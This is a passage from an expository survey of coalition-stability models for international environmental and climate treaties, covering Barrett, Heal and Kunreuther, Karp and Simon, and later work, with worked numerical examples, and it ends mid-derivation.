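Whether emissions can fall below zero depends partly on the pollutant. A country can't emit a negative amount of sulphur, but it could in principle have negative net emissions of carbon dioxide by planting forests or capturing the gas from the air. Diamantoudi and colleagues dismiss large coalitions where damage is high and cleaning up is expensive on the grounds that net emissions can't be negative, which for carbon dioxide is an assumption about technology.

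The cap was harmless in the ten-country example, but in other models it changes the size of the coalition. In the earlier five-country example, three countries form a stable coalition and abate 3 units each. If no country can abate more than 2 units, a pair still forms, and each outsider gets a payoff of 13. A third country that joined would raise its own abatement from 1 unit to 2, but the original two would already be at their limit and couldn't abate more in response. The third country would get 12 instead of 13, so it stays out.

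Any cap between 1 and 3 units has this effect. The cap acts like a marginal cost curve that becomes vertical at that level, and it removes the reason to join, which was that the other members would abate more in return.

A cap can also make large coalitions possible. Barrett's on/off model limits each country to one unit of abatement. Without that cap, a coalition large enough to benefit from abating would always want to abate more, so the model would have no solution and could not produce its large stable coalitions.

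## From 2006: thresholds and technologies that pay only when many adopt them

In most of the earlier models, a country prefers not to act, however many others do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. From 2006 economists looked more closely at coordination games, in which a country wants to act if enough others do, as a driver wants to keep to the side of the road that other drivers use. Such a game usually has at least two equilibria, or outcomes in which no country gains by changing its choice alone. In one, every country acts, and in another, none does. A treaty only has to move countries to the equilibrium in which all of them act, because none then wants to stop.

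### Technologies that get cheaper as others adopt them

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett asked whether treaties could do better by promoting a new technology than by limiting emissions. According to Rubio's *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (2015), Barrett considered two agreements, one to fund research into a technology that eliminates emissions and one to get countries to adopt it. When the benefits and costs of adoption are linear, the usual result holds, and many countries join only if the agreement leaves them little better off. The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which costs each country less as more countries adopt it. Karp and Simon note that participation then becomes a coordination game, in which all countries may take part.

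Suppose each of five countries can switch to a clean technology, and each switch is worth 2 to every country. A country that switches alone pays 4.50, and this cost falls by 1 for each other country that switches.

| Other countries that switch | Cost of switching | Net gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 3.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

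Once three countries have switched, the other two gain by following. If the cost stayed at 4.50, this would be the on/off model, with three members and a total gain of 16.50 out of a possible 27.50. With falling costs, all five switch and gain a total of 47.50. Participation is higher where there is more to gain, which contradicts the inverse claim. But no country gains by switching first, so there is also an equilibrium in which none switch.

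In the lecture slides *Getting to Zero* (2022), Barrett proposes a treaty that removes the risk of going first. Countries decide whether to join, members decide together whether to switch, and outsiders then decide individually. The members switch only if there are enough of them to make switching worthwhile for everyone else. Barrett concludes that all countries join and all switch. In the five-country example, a fourth country gets 9.50 whether it joins or not, so full membership again depends on indifferent countries joining. This matters less than in the on/off model, because all five switch either way.

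Increasing returns have to be strong enough to outweigh free riding. Where they aren't, Barrett suggests, research could lower the cost of switching until they are. But he also considers a case where the research budget is worthwhile for all countries together but too large for any one of them. Countries then have to cooperate to fund the research, which moves the free-rider problem from adoption to research. The slides quote an estimate that research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar panels, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. If solar power is typical, a treaty that relied on adoption alone would miss the largest source of savings.

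Switching can also be the wrong target. In one of Barrett's cases, it leaves countries better off than if each cut emissions on its own, but worse off than if they cooperated fully on cuts.

### Research that makes abatement worth doing alone

A 2010 model by Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw does not rely on increasing returns. Its key assumption, as Karp and Simon summarise it, is that research can make abatement so cheap that each country will do the socially best amount whatever the others do. Countries then need to agree only on research, not on abatement.

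An invented case shows how few members such an agreement may need. In the earlier on/off example, a unit of abatement costs 3.50 and is worth 1 to each of five countries. Suppose a research programme costing 10 would cut the cost of abatement to 0.90. Every country would then abate for its own sake and get 5 − 0.90 = 4.10. Three countries would together get 12.30, enough to justify paying for the programme, but two would get only 8.20. The stable size is therefore three, because if one left, the other two would drop the programme. All five countries abate, and their total gain, net of the programme's cost, is 10.50, the most they could achieve.

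In this example a small coalition secures everything, so the claim that stable coalitions are small holds without the pessimism that usually comes with it. The example also qualifies the finding that cheaper abatement shrinks coalitions in the on/off model. Coalitions shrink until the cost of abating a unit falls below its value to a single country, at which point no country needs a coalition to abate. Rubio reports a similar outcome in Hoel and de Zeeuw's 2014 model, where countries differ and members may pay for the research while outsiders adopt the result.

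Rubio's own model gives large coalitions for another reason. Its linear damage and quadratic research costs are much like the functions that lead to three members in the standard model, but members share all their research with one another, while outsiders benefit from only part of it. Suppose outsiders get half the benefit of others' research, and damage is high enough that every country wants to eliminate its emissions. In a coalition of five, each member then does a fifth of the research the technology requires. A country that left and still wanted the technology would have to do two-thirds of that research.

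Rubio finds that the coalition of all countries is stable when damage is high and outsiders learn little from members, and that its gains can be large. The result depends heavily on the second condition. Members keep knowledge from outsiders, which the standard participation game doesn't allow.

### Groups that tip the rest

Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, make the treaty itself more attractive as it grows. They assume that each new member raises what the remaining countries would gain by joining. With linear benefits and quadratic costs, by contrast, that gain falls with every member after the second. They offer three reasons for their assumption:

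- Members can share the fixed cost of developing new technologies.
- A country's industries lose less business to foreign rivals when more of those rivals face the same rules.
- Members may put tariffs on goods from outsiders, which hurt more as more countries impose them.

Under this assumption, a small group of countries may be able to make all the others want to join. Heal and Kunreuther call such a group a tipping set, and their example is unleaded petrol. The United States moved first, finding a replacement for lead and working out how to adapt car engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to follow because they exported to the US, so other countries only had to convert their refineries.

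One of their numerical examples shows both how tipping works and what can go wrong. Ten players, numbered 1 to 10, each choose whether to join. A player who joins gets one point for every other player who has joined, and a player who stays out gets 0.91 times their own number. If player 10 joins, player 1 does better by joining too, getting 1 point instead of 0.91. Player 2 then joins to get 2 points instead of 1.82, and so on up to player 9.

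All ten joining is not an equilibrium with these numbers, although Heal and Kunreuther say it is. Player ten gets 9 points inside and would get 9.10 outside, so it leaves, and the others then leave one after another. Changing 0.91 to 0.89 makes all ten joining an equilibrium. The country that starts a cascade of joining must still want to be a member once the others have joined.

The general theorem leaves the same question open, because its proof that some smaller group can tip the rest assumes that full membership is an equilibrium. For a climate treaty, Heal and Kunreuther's argument requires that staying out eventually cost more than joining. Tariffs could achieve this. If joining became cheaper but still cost a country more than it gained from joining, free riding would continue.

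They conceded that the European Union couldn't be a tipping set, since it had already adopted limits and urged others to follow. But they thought it might form one with China, because European subsidies and Chinese factories had helped cut the price of solar panels from $8 per watt to under $2 in two years. The idea reappears in Global Tipping Points' *International climate governance and the diffusion of political change* (2023), which describes small clubs of ambitious countries as possible tipping sets.

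### A disaster at a known threshold

Abatement can become a coordination game without new technology or tariffs if it brings no benefit until total abatement reaches a threshold. Suppose that five countries each gain 10 if a disaster is averted, that averting it requires all five to abate, and that abating costs each country 3. If the other four abate, a country that held back would save 3 but lose 10. A country that left the coalition would therefore still want to abate, so it would gain nothing by leaving. The coalition of five is stable and secures the whole potential gain, 50 − 15 = 35. Nobody abating is also an equilibrium, since a country that abated alone would bear the cost of 3 without averting the disaster.

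Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds a threshold of this kind to linear benefits and quadratic costs. Each unit of abatement is worth b to every country, and abating q units costs cq²/2. Each of the N countries also loses X if total abatement is below a threshold T, which is higher than ordinary damage would justify. If every country abates its share, T/N, none wants to fall short as long as

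X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)²

In Barrett's example there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and T is 600, so each country must abate 30 units. A country that dropped to 1 unit, the amount it would choose alone, would save 449.50 in costs and lose 29 in ordinary benefits, for a net gain of 420.50. The threat of losing at least that much is enough to deter it, and all 20 countries form a stable coalition.

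If X is 500, full cooperation raises total welfare by 12,610, while the usual coalition of three would raise it by 108. A large coalition and large gains occur together here, so neither half of the small-coalition paradox holds.

But averting the disaster is worthwhile for the group once X reaches 50. Between 50 and 420.50, all countries would like to avert it, but a treaty fails to make them do so. This gap exists only because abatement has other benefits. If b were zero, both limits would be 450. The other benefits make the effort worthwhile for the group at a much smaller X, but each country counts only its own share of them.

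There is also an equilibrium in which no country tries to reach the threshold. If 19 countries abate 1 unit each, the last would have to abate 581 units to reach it, at a cost of about 169,000. Barrett argues that a treaty can steer countries to the better outcome, but acknowledges that this relies on the coalition moving first. As in his 1994 model, a country that leaves can then abate more than it did as a member. When X is 500, it abates 32.6 units instead of 30.

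Without a treaty, groups can miss a threshold even when every member would gain from reaching it, as happened in an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues that Barrett discusses. Students in groups of six received €40 each, and each group had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. If a group fell short, each member had a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett blames a rule that stopped the players from communicating. That seems plausible, because if every player had contributed €2 in every round, each would have kept €20 for certain, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed.

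### When the threshold is uncertain

Coordination is harder if countries don't know how much abatement they need. In the five-country example, suppose the required number of countries is equally likely to be anything from one to five. Each country that abates then adds a fifth of 10, or 2, to everyone's expected payoff and bears a cost of 3. This is the on/off model again. Two countries are willing to abate together but one alone is not, so the stable coalition size is two. The total expected gain is then 14, although full cooperation would still achieve 35.

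The range of uncertainty matters, as other ranges for the same example show. The potential gain is 35 in every row.

| Countries needed (equally likely) | What the fifth country's abatement is worth to it | Stable size | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 4 or 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| 3 to 5 | 3.33 | 5 | 35 |
| 2 to 5 | 2.50 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Full cooperation holds until a country's own abatement is worth less to it than the 3 it costs. The countries in the last two rows do worse even though, on average, fewer of them need to abate.

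Barrett concludes that uncertainty about the threshold is very likely to turn coordination back into a prisoners' dilemma. Expected damage then rises gradually as abatement falls, so a country that abates slightly less adds only slightly to the risk. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect in his model, because countries respond only to the expected loss.

He overstates how quickly coordination collapses. In his 20-country example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 590 and 610. He calculates that countries will coordinate to eliminate the risk only if X is at least 8,703, compared with 421 when the threshold is known to be 600. But his payoff function gives a much lower figure. Suppose the other 19 countries each abate 30.5 units. If the last country abates slightly less, it saves about 29.50 for each unit it cuts, after allowing for lost benefits, and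 each of those units raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. An X of 590 is therefore enough to deter it. That is also enough to deter it from dropping all the way to 1 unit, which would save it only 435.

This narrow range raises the required loss by about 40 per cent rather than twentyfold. For a range from 450 to 750, the same method gives 10,950, much closer to Barrett's 13,323. His conclusion holds when uncertainty is wide compared with what one country can do, but a little uncertainty need not destroy a treaty.

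Laboratory evidence supports the broad contrast. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that a known threshold made successful collective action almost certain, even when players didn't know how much they would lose by crossing it. When players didn't know exactly where the threshold was, they failed to avoid crossing it.

Better science could therefore help countries cooperate. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg discuss research into early warning signals of an approaching threshold. Barrett cautions in his 2013 paper that such signals can miss real thresholds and suggest false ones. They also appear only when the threshold is near, by which time avoiding it quickly would be expensive.

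*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements: The Role of Climate Tipping* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) finds that if only a high level of emissions would trigger a disaster, the possibility of one doesn't change the stable number of members. Barrett advises negotiators to look for ways to sustain cooperation that don't depend on natural thresholds. He points to trade restrictions, which in his view helped turn the Montreal Protocol into a coordination game, and to standards for technologies that become more useful as more countries adopt them.

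## 2013: Karp and Simon's result for general cost functions

Larry Karp and Leo Simon, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, kept the benefits of abatement linear but allowed any cost function in which each unit of abatement costs at least as much as the last. They found that the curvature of marginal cost determines how many countries join. If marginal cost rises in a straight line or ever faster, a stable coalition generally has at most three members. If it flattens out in the right place, all countries can form a stable coalition, even when the gains from cooperation are large.

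Karp and Simon's article in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* has the same abstract as the working paper that contains the proofs. Rauscher's *Stable International Environmental Agreements: Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* (2019) adapts diagrams from the published article and describes the same kinked cost curves, so the central argument appears to be the same in both versions.

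### Splitting the joiner's gain

Karp and Simon split the joiner's gain into two parts by imagining that the n-th country joins in two steps.

The joining country first raises its abatement from the outsider's level to the level that members choose in a coalition of n − 1, while all other countries keep theirs unchanged. This leaves it worse off, because the outsider's level was already best for it. Karp and Simon call this loss unilateral action, or UA(n).

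Then all n members, including the new one, move up together to the level that suits a coalition of n. The new member gains from this, because every unit it adds comes with a unit from each of the others. Karp and Simon call this gain collective response, or CR(n). The joiner's gain is the difference:

g(n) = CR(n) − UA(n)

If each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, an outsider abates q₀ and each member of a coalition of n abates qₙ, the two parts are:

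UA(n) = [C(qₙ₋₁) − C(q₀)] − (qₙ₋₁ − q₀)

CR(n) = n(qₙ − qₙ₋₁) − [C(qₙ) − C(qₙ₋₁)]

The same split works for the five-country example from the start, where each unit is worth 2 and abating q units costs q².

| New member | Catches up | Loss, UA | All members then go | Gain, CR | g(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | already level | 0 | from 1 to 2 units | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | from 1 to 2 units | 1 | from 2 to 3 units | 1 | 0 |
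| 4th | from 1 to 3 units | 4 | from 3 to 4 units | 1 | −3 |
| 5th | from 1 to 4 units | 9 | from 4 to 5 units | 1 | −8 |

The coalition stops growing because the collective response is worth the same to each new member, while each has further to catch up than the last, at a cost that rises with the square of n − 2. A larger coalition can be stable only if catching up costs less or the collective response is worth more.

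### A formula for any cost function

Let S(p) be the amount a country abates if it is willing to pay up to p for its last unit. Economists call this function inverse marginal cost because it gives the amount of abatement at each marginal cost. An outsider abates S(1), and each member of a coalition of n countries abates S(n).

The cost of raising abatement from S(a) to S(b) is the area under the marginal cost curve between those two amounts. In terms of S, that area is

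bS(b) − aS(a) − ∫ₐᵇ S(p)dp

where the integral is the area under S between a and b. Putting this into the two parts gives

UA(n) = (n − 2)S(n−1) − ∫₁ⁿ⁻¹ S(p)dp

CR(n) = ∫ₙ₋₁ⁿ S(p)dp − S(n−1)

and subtracting one from the other leaves

g(n) = ∫₁ⁿ S(p)dp − (n − 1)S(n−1)

Dividing by n − 1 shows that the n-th country is willing to join if the average of S(p) between p = 1 and p = n is at least S(n−1). This is hard to satisfy when n is large, because n − 1 is then close to the top of the range. The average can be that high only if S hardly rises before p reaches n − 1, or rises a great deal just after it.

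### When marginal cost is straight or convex

Karp and Simon prove their pessimistic result by comparing areas on a graph of marginal cost against abatement. UA(n) is the area below the marginal cost curve and above the horizontal line at height 1, from the outsider's abatement level to qₙ₋₁, where the curve reaches height n − 1. CR(n) is the area above the curve and below the horizontal line at height n, from qₙ₋₁ to qₙ.

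If marginal cost is a straight line, both areas are triangles with the same slope. UA has height n − 2 and CR has height 1, so UA's area is (n − 2)² times CR's. The areas are equal when n = 3, but when n = 4 the loss (UA) is four times the gain (CR).

If marginal cost is strictly convex, its curve lies above the tangent at qₙ₋₁ everywhere except where the two touch. This leaves less area between the curve and the horizontal line at height n, so CR is smaller than the triangle the tangent would give. For the same reason, UA is larger than its triangle. When marginal cost was linear, the loss was at least as large as the gain for n of 3 or more. Now it is strictly larger, so no third country joins.

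The formula gives a shorter proof. When marginal cost is convex, S is concave, and the average of a concave function over a range is no higher than its value at the midpoint. The midpoint between 1 and n is (n + 1)/2, which equals n − 1 when n = 3 and is smaller when n is 4 or more. So the average of S is below S(n − 1) when there are more than three members, and also at three if the convexity is strict. With two members, the average only has to reach S(1), the lowest value in the range, so a second country never loses by joining. The stable coalition therefore has exactly two members when marginal cost is strictly convex.

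Karp and Simon proved for the whole class what Barrett had proved for a single convex function. Their result supports the claim that stable coalitions are small, but it contradicts the claim that they shrink as the gains from cooperation grow. Throughout this class, the coalition has two or three members whether those gains are large or small.

The proposition requires marginal cost to start at or below 1, so that the first bit of abatement isn't too expensive for a country acting alone. Karp and Simon state this condition early in the paper but leave it out of their conclusion. The on/off model violates this condition, which is why it can have large coalitions although its marginal cost never bends downwards.

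The exception extends beyond on/off choices. Suppose there are five countries, each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, and each country's marginal cost starts at 3.50 and rises linearly by 1 per unit. No coalition of fewer than four abates. In a coalition of four, each member abates half a unit and gets 2 in benefits at a cost of 1.875. If one leaves, the other three stop abating and it gets nothing. The fifth country stays out because it gets 2 as an outsider and would net 1.125 as a member. So a coalition of four of the five countries is stable with an ordinary linear marginal cost. Where no country would abate alone, convex marginal cost doesn't by itself make coalitions small.

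### A kink that makes large coalitions stable

To reverse the result, Karp and Simon start with a linear marginal cost, q/M, and choose a coalition size n̄ to make stable. They keep this marginal cost up to (n̄ − 1)M units, the amount each member of a coalition of n̄ − 1 would abate. Beyond that point, marginal cost rises more slowly, with slope 1/K instead of 1/M, where K is larger than M.

The n̄-th country has as much catching up to do as before, so UA(n̄) is still M(n̄ − 2)²/2. But the members now respond to its arrival along the flatter line, which makes CR(n̄) equal to K/2. The country is willing to join if

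K ≥ (n̄ − 2)²M

so the later part of the line must be (n̄ − 2)² times flatter than the earlier part. The table gives the smallest flattening that works.

| Size to make stable | Times flatter | Each member's abatement before the last country joins | And after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3M | 7M |
| 5 | 9 | 4M | 13M |
| 10 | 64 | 9M | 73M |
| 20 | 324 | 19M | 343M |
| 200 | 39,204 | 199M | 39,403M |

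In a world of ten countries with M = 1, if all ten join, each abates 73 units at a cost of 648.50 and receives benefits of 730, for a net gain of 81.50. If one leaves, it abates only one unit and saves 648. The other nine are then willing to pay only 9 for their last unit, which is where the flat stretch begins, so each cuts its abatement from 73 units to 9. Total abatement falls from 730 to 82, and the country that left loses 648 in benefits, the same amount it saved, so it has no reason to leave. If the later line were slightly flatter, leaving would make the country worse off, so the coalition of ten doesn't depend on a tie.

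Before the flattening, full cooperation among these countries would have gained 405, of which the stable coalition of three secured 48. After it, full cooperation gains 720, and a stable coalition secures all of it. Abatement is cheaper, the gains from cooperation are larger, and a stable coalition can have ten members instead of three, which contradicts both halves of the paradox.

However, three countries can still form a stable coalition, and they still gain only 48. The flat stretch begins at nine units, and neither a country acting alone nor a coalition of three abates that much, so the cheaper technology doesn't lower their costs. The coalition also can't grow from three members to ten one country at a time, because each country from the fourth to the ninth would lose by joining, and the ninth would lose 24. The large coalition forms only if each country expects the other nine to be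 in it.

Karp and Simon state that a coalition of three remains stable whatever larger coalition the kink supports. This is true if the larger coalition has at least five members. But if the kink is just enough to support a coalition of four, the fourth country is indifferent between joining and staying out. Karp and Simon assume that indifferent countries join, so the coalition of three is no longer stable.

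### Coal, gas and solar

A choice between technologies can produce a bend of this kind, even though a kink of the right size in the right place looks contrived. Karp and Simon show how in their other example, which they adapted from a 2008 paper by Baker and Adu-Bonnah on energy research.

Each country generates its electricity from coal, gas, solar power or a mixture of them. A country that uses only coal emits one unit. Replacing all its coal with solar power eliminates these emissions at a cost of c, and replacing it all with gas cuts them by a fraction x at a cost of a. Each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country. Suppose there are ten countries, solar costs 5.30, and gas costs 0.60 and halves emissions.

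Without gas, this is the on/off model. Six countries join and switch to solar, and total welfare is 28.20 higher than if nobody acted.

Once gas is available, no country switches to it alone, because switching would cost it 0.60 for a benefit of 0.50. Two countries acting together do switch, and each gains 0.40. A third stays out, because it would bear a cost of 0.60 to add half a unit to the pair's abatement. A coalition of two is therefore stable, and it raises total welfare by only 8.80.

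A coalition of ten is also stable. Switching from gas to solar costs another 4.70 and removes another half unit, so it costs 9.40 per unit, which is worthwhile only for a coalition of ten. All ten countries switch to solar, and each gains 4.70. If one leaves, the remaining nine fall back on gas and the country that left gets 9 × 0.50 = 4.50, so each country prefers to stay. Total welfare is 47 higher than if nobody acted.

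The members of the large coalition don't use gas, but the option of using it holds the coalition together. If gas didn't exist, nine countries would carry on with solar after a departure, and the country that left would get a benefit of 9 at no cost. Because gas is available, the nine would switch to it instead, since it is cheap though only partly effective, and the switch would punish the country that left. The invention of gas can therefore raise total welfare by two-thirds or cut it by more than two-thirds, depending on which of the two coalitions forms.

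Small changes in the numbers can remove the large coalition.

| Cost of solar | Cost of gas | Emissions cut by gas | Stable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 and 10 |
| 5.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5.30 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 5.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2 and 9 |

Cheaper solar power can break up the coalition, just as more expensive solar power might. At a cost of 5.05, nine countries are enough to make solar worthwhile, so if one country left a coalition of ten, the others would keep using solar and the one that left would go unpunished. A coalition of nine also fails, but narrowly. Each member gains 3.95, while a country that left would gain 4 even though the other eight would fall back on gas.

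Karp and Simon prove that more expensive gas can only make a solar coalition harder to sustain, because the remaining members are then more inclined to stick with solar after a departure. The cost of solar and the amount by which gas cuts emissions have no such consistent effect. Raising or lowering either can create a large coalition or destroy it.

Karp and Simon call the result fragile, which is fair for any exact set of numbers, but large coalitions aren't rare in this example. If the cost of solar varies while the figures for gas stay fixed, and there are enough countries, a solar coalition is stable for a share (1 − a)/(1 − x) of the possible costs. That share is 80 per cent when gas costs 0.60 and 30 per cent when it costs 0.85, and it approaches 100 per cent as the cost of gas falls towards 0.50. But below 0.50, every country would switch to gas on its own, and a treaty could add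 only about 2 to total welfare instead of 47.

### The smallest cost reduction that works

Karp and Simon also worked out how much cheaper abatement has to become before a coalition of a given size is stable. They measure a cost reduction by the area between the old and new marginal cost curves, and they consider only reductions that don't raise marginal cost anywhere. If a country would gain by leaving a coalition of n̄ under the old costs, the smallest reduction that makes it stay is

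−g(n̄)

which is exactly the amount it would have gained by leaving. When marginal cost was a straight line to begin with, this equals M(n̄ − 1)(n̄ − 3)/2, or 31.5M for a coalition of ten.

A cost reduction that leads the smaller coalition of n̄ − 1 to abate more makes leaving more attractive, because the country that leaves benefits from that abatement without paying for it. The most economical reduction therefore keeps abatement the same for outsiders and for members of coalitions of n̄ − 1 and n̄. It lowers the cost of units that members abate and outsiders don't, so the whole saving goes to countries that join.

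In the world of ten countries with M = 1, one such reduction holds marginal cost at 1 from the first unit to 8.875 units. Marginal cost then climbs steeply to 9 at the ninth unit and is unchanged after that. Ten units of abatement now cost 18.50 instead of 50, a saving of 31.50. Each member of a coalition of ten abates 10 units, and if one left, each of the other nine would drop to 9. The coalition is stable because a joining country can now raise its abatement from an outsider's level to a member's at much lower cost. Members don't have to abate eight times as much when the last country joins, as they did with the kinked curve.

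But each of those 7.875 extra units now costs a country acting alone 1 and brings it a benefit of 1, so it is indifferent to abating them. Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent outsider chooses the lowest amount. Under that assumption, the treaty raises total welfare by 720. If outsiders chose the highest amount, or if those units cost slightly less than 1 each, every country would abate about 8.875 units without a treaty, and full cooperation would add only about 11. A marginal cost slightly above 1 would remove the tie and preserve the large gains, but it would require a slightly larger reduction. Even so, the smallest reduction that produces a large coalition comes very close to making the treaty hardly necessary.

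This measure excludes the gas example because gas raises the cost of the second half of a country's abatement from 5.30 to 9.40 per unit. Karp and Simon point out that much smaller reductions in marginal cost could have supported the same coalition if they had allowed marginal cost to rise in places.

### When benefits level off

The formula for g(n) no longer applies if benefits level off, because outsiders then abate less when the coalition abates more. Karp and Simon prove that a suitable cost reduction can still make a coalition of at least n̄ countries stable, for any n̄ up to the number of countries in the world. The proof assumes that the coalition and outsiders move simultaneously, and an online appendix extends it to a coalition that moves first.

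Karp and Simon again make marginal cost almost flat and then almost vertical. The steep part starts just below the amount that members of a coalition of n̄ − 1 would choose, and outsiders choose an amount on it. This solves both problems. A country that joins has to do very little more to match the other members, and outsiders barely cut back when the coalition grows because their marginal cost is so steep. Only the collective response remains, and the new member always gains from it.

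This proves that the coalition can be large, but it may still achieve little because outsiders already abate nearly as much as members. With Barrett's functions for ten countries and k = 1, full cooperation originally gains 920. After Karp and Simon's cost reduction for a coalition of ten, every country abates about 9 units without a treaty and about 9.09 with all ten in it. The coalition of all ten is stable, but it raises total welfare by less than 0.5. In this case, their construction therefore produces the pattern that the inverse claim describes, a large coalition with little to gain.

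Large coalitions with large gains are still possible when benefits level off slightly. If the later part of the kinked curve is a little flatter than it needs to be, all ten countries strictly prefer to stay, and they still do if benefits level off by a small enough amount. Karp and Simon's proof doesn't establish how much benefits can level off before the large gains disappear.

### Whether real costs have this shape

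These existence results prove that some permissible cost functions support large coalitions, which refutes the view that the participation game always leads to small ones. They are not evidence that any real policy has such a cost function. Karp and Simon warn in their conclusion against treating the results as sufficient grounds for optimism, because the necessary cost functions might be difficult to design in practice.

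Karp and Simon offer one general reason to expect suitable shapes. When a country can choose among several technologies, its marginal cost rises in steps, and a curve with steps is not convex. This is correct, but small steps make little difference. In the ten-country world with a straight-line marginal cost, g(10) is −31.5M. If steps replace the straight line but never change the amount a country would abate at a given marginal cost by more than half of M, then by the formula g(10) changes by at most 9M and stays well below zero. The gas example works because it has only two technologies, each covering half of a country's emissions. With dozens of technologies at evenly spread costs, the steps would nearly disappear.

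The best-known estimate of worldwide abatement costs, published by the consultancy McKinsey in 2009, gives little support for the favourable shape. According to Rauscher, the curve starts with some options that save money, then runs nearly straight with some kinks, and becomes convex for ambitious cuts. If each country's curve looked like that and benefits were linear, the participation game would again predict two or three members unless a kink was large and in the right place. But a worldwide curve can smooth out large steps in individual countries, so this evidence is only suggestive.

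Economists have treated the result as sound but exceptional. Edward Elgar, an academic publisher, lists the article under "Technical Advances" in a collection of papers on environmental treaties. Finus, Furini and Rohrer, in *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters*, mention it in a footnote as an exception that uses "non-standard" cost functions. They study countries that can adapt to climate change as well as limit it, and find that the paradox holds for every combination of assumptions they consider plausible. But in some proofs they assume that all third derivatives are zero, which makes marginal cost a straight line and rules out the curvature that Karp and Simon found to matter. The functions are "non-standard" in the sense that economists usually assume others, but economists had not chosen the standard ones based on measurements of the relevant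 part of the curve.

Karp continued to think his colleagues had drawn too strong a conclusion. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, write that relaxing the assumed functions might reverse the pessimistic conclusions, but that these conclusions remain influential in the profession. They add that when costs are a power function of abatement, the gains from cooperation don't simply fall as the stable coalition grows, so the claim of an inverse relationship is unwarranted as a general rule. They cite William Nordhaus as an example of the pessimism's influence. In 2015 he reasoned from one of the simplest models that countries might need trade sanctions to solve climate change.

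Karp and Simon presented their result as a challenge to advisers who tell governments that a successful treaty needs a way to punish outsiders. The result undercuts that advice where its only support is a model with convex marginal cost, but it doesn't show that a treaty without sanctions would work. Whether one would work depends on how costs behave at levels of abatement that only a nearly complete coalition would choose, and there is little data on those costs when few countries cooperate.

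## 2018 to 2026: how extreme the payoffs must be, and the part played by the stability rule

Karp and Simon drew their kinked curve to support a large coalition, so it doesn't show how unusual such a curve would be. One way to find out is to change quadratic costs gradually and see how far they must move before a fourth country joins. Two later families of functions make this possible. Other papers from the same years attribute small coalitions instead to the model's assumption about what the remaining members do when one country leaves.

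### How flat marginal cost has to be

Karp and Sakamoto keep benefits linear and let the cost of abating q units be q^γ/γ, where γ is now an exponent greater than 1. Marginal cost is therefore q^(γ−1), which is linear when γ = 2, convex when γ is above 2 and concave when it is below 2. They find that the stable coalition has two members when γ is above 2, has three when γ equals 2, and grows towards including all countries as γ falls towards 1. The value of a unit of abatement does not affect the coalition's size.

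The thresholds in between follow from Karp and Simon's formula for the joiner's gain. A country willing to pay up to p for its last unit abates p^(1/(γ−1)) units. With β = γ/(γ−1), the formula becomes

g(n) = (n^β − 1)/β − (n − 1)^β

The table gives the highest γ at which each coalition is stable. Its last two columns are percentages of each member's abatement in that coalition.

| Members | Highest γ | Rise in marginal cost when abatement doubles | Remaining members' abatement if one leaves | An outsider's abatement |
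|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.18 | 13% | 20% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 8% | 12% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 2% | 3% | Practically none |

Marginal cost is concave for every γ below 2, yet the coalition stays at three members until γ has fallen most of the way to 1. A large coalition therefore requires a marginal cost curve that is almost flat, not just concave.

The last two columns show how strange the payoffs then become. Suppose each member of a coalition of four cuts its emissions to zero. If one leaves, the other three each cut their emissions by only 20 per cent, and the country that left cuts its own by only 0.05 per cent. In a coalition of ten, if one member leaves, the other nine reduce their abatement by 97 per cent.

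### Whether larger coalitions go with smaller gains

Karp and Sakamoto use this family to reject the inverse claim as a general rule. An example with ten countries, where each unit of abatement is worth 0.1 to every country, shows why.

| γ | Stable size | Gains from full cooperation | Share of gains secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 2 | 3 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1.18 | 4 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 1.035 | 9 | 0.3 | 17% |
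| 1.03 | 10 | 0.3 | 100% |

From the first row to the second, the coalition and the gains both grow. As γ falls below 2, the coalition keeps growing but the gains shrink, as in Barrett's paradox. This drop in gains depends on the scale of the problem. If each unit is worth 1 instead of 0.1, larger coalitions always go with larger gains. The stable sizes and the shares stay the same, while the gains rise from 114 at γ = 3 to 405 at γ = 2 and about 5.5 million at γ = 1.18.

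The share column is more discouraging. Moving from quadratic costs to γ = 1.18 adds a member but cuts the coalition's share of the possible gains from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. The share falls because flatter costs help a coalition of ten far more than a coalition of four, and the coalition of ten doesn't form. Even a coalition of nine of the ten countries secures only about a sixth of the possible gains.

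### Benefits that barely level off

Accinelli, Afsar and colleagues (2025), in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation in the case of quasi‐linear utilities*, change the benefits instead. Each unit a country contributes costs it 1, however many it contributes, and total contributions r give every country a benefit of r^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly benefits level off.

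The condition for a stable coalition takes a few steps to derive:

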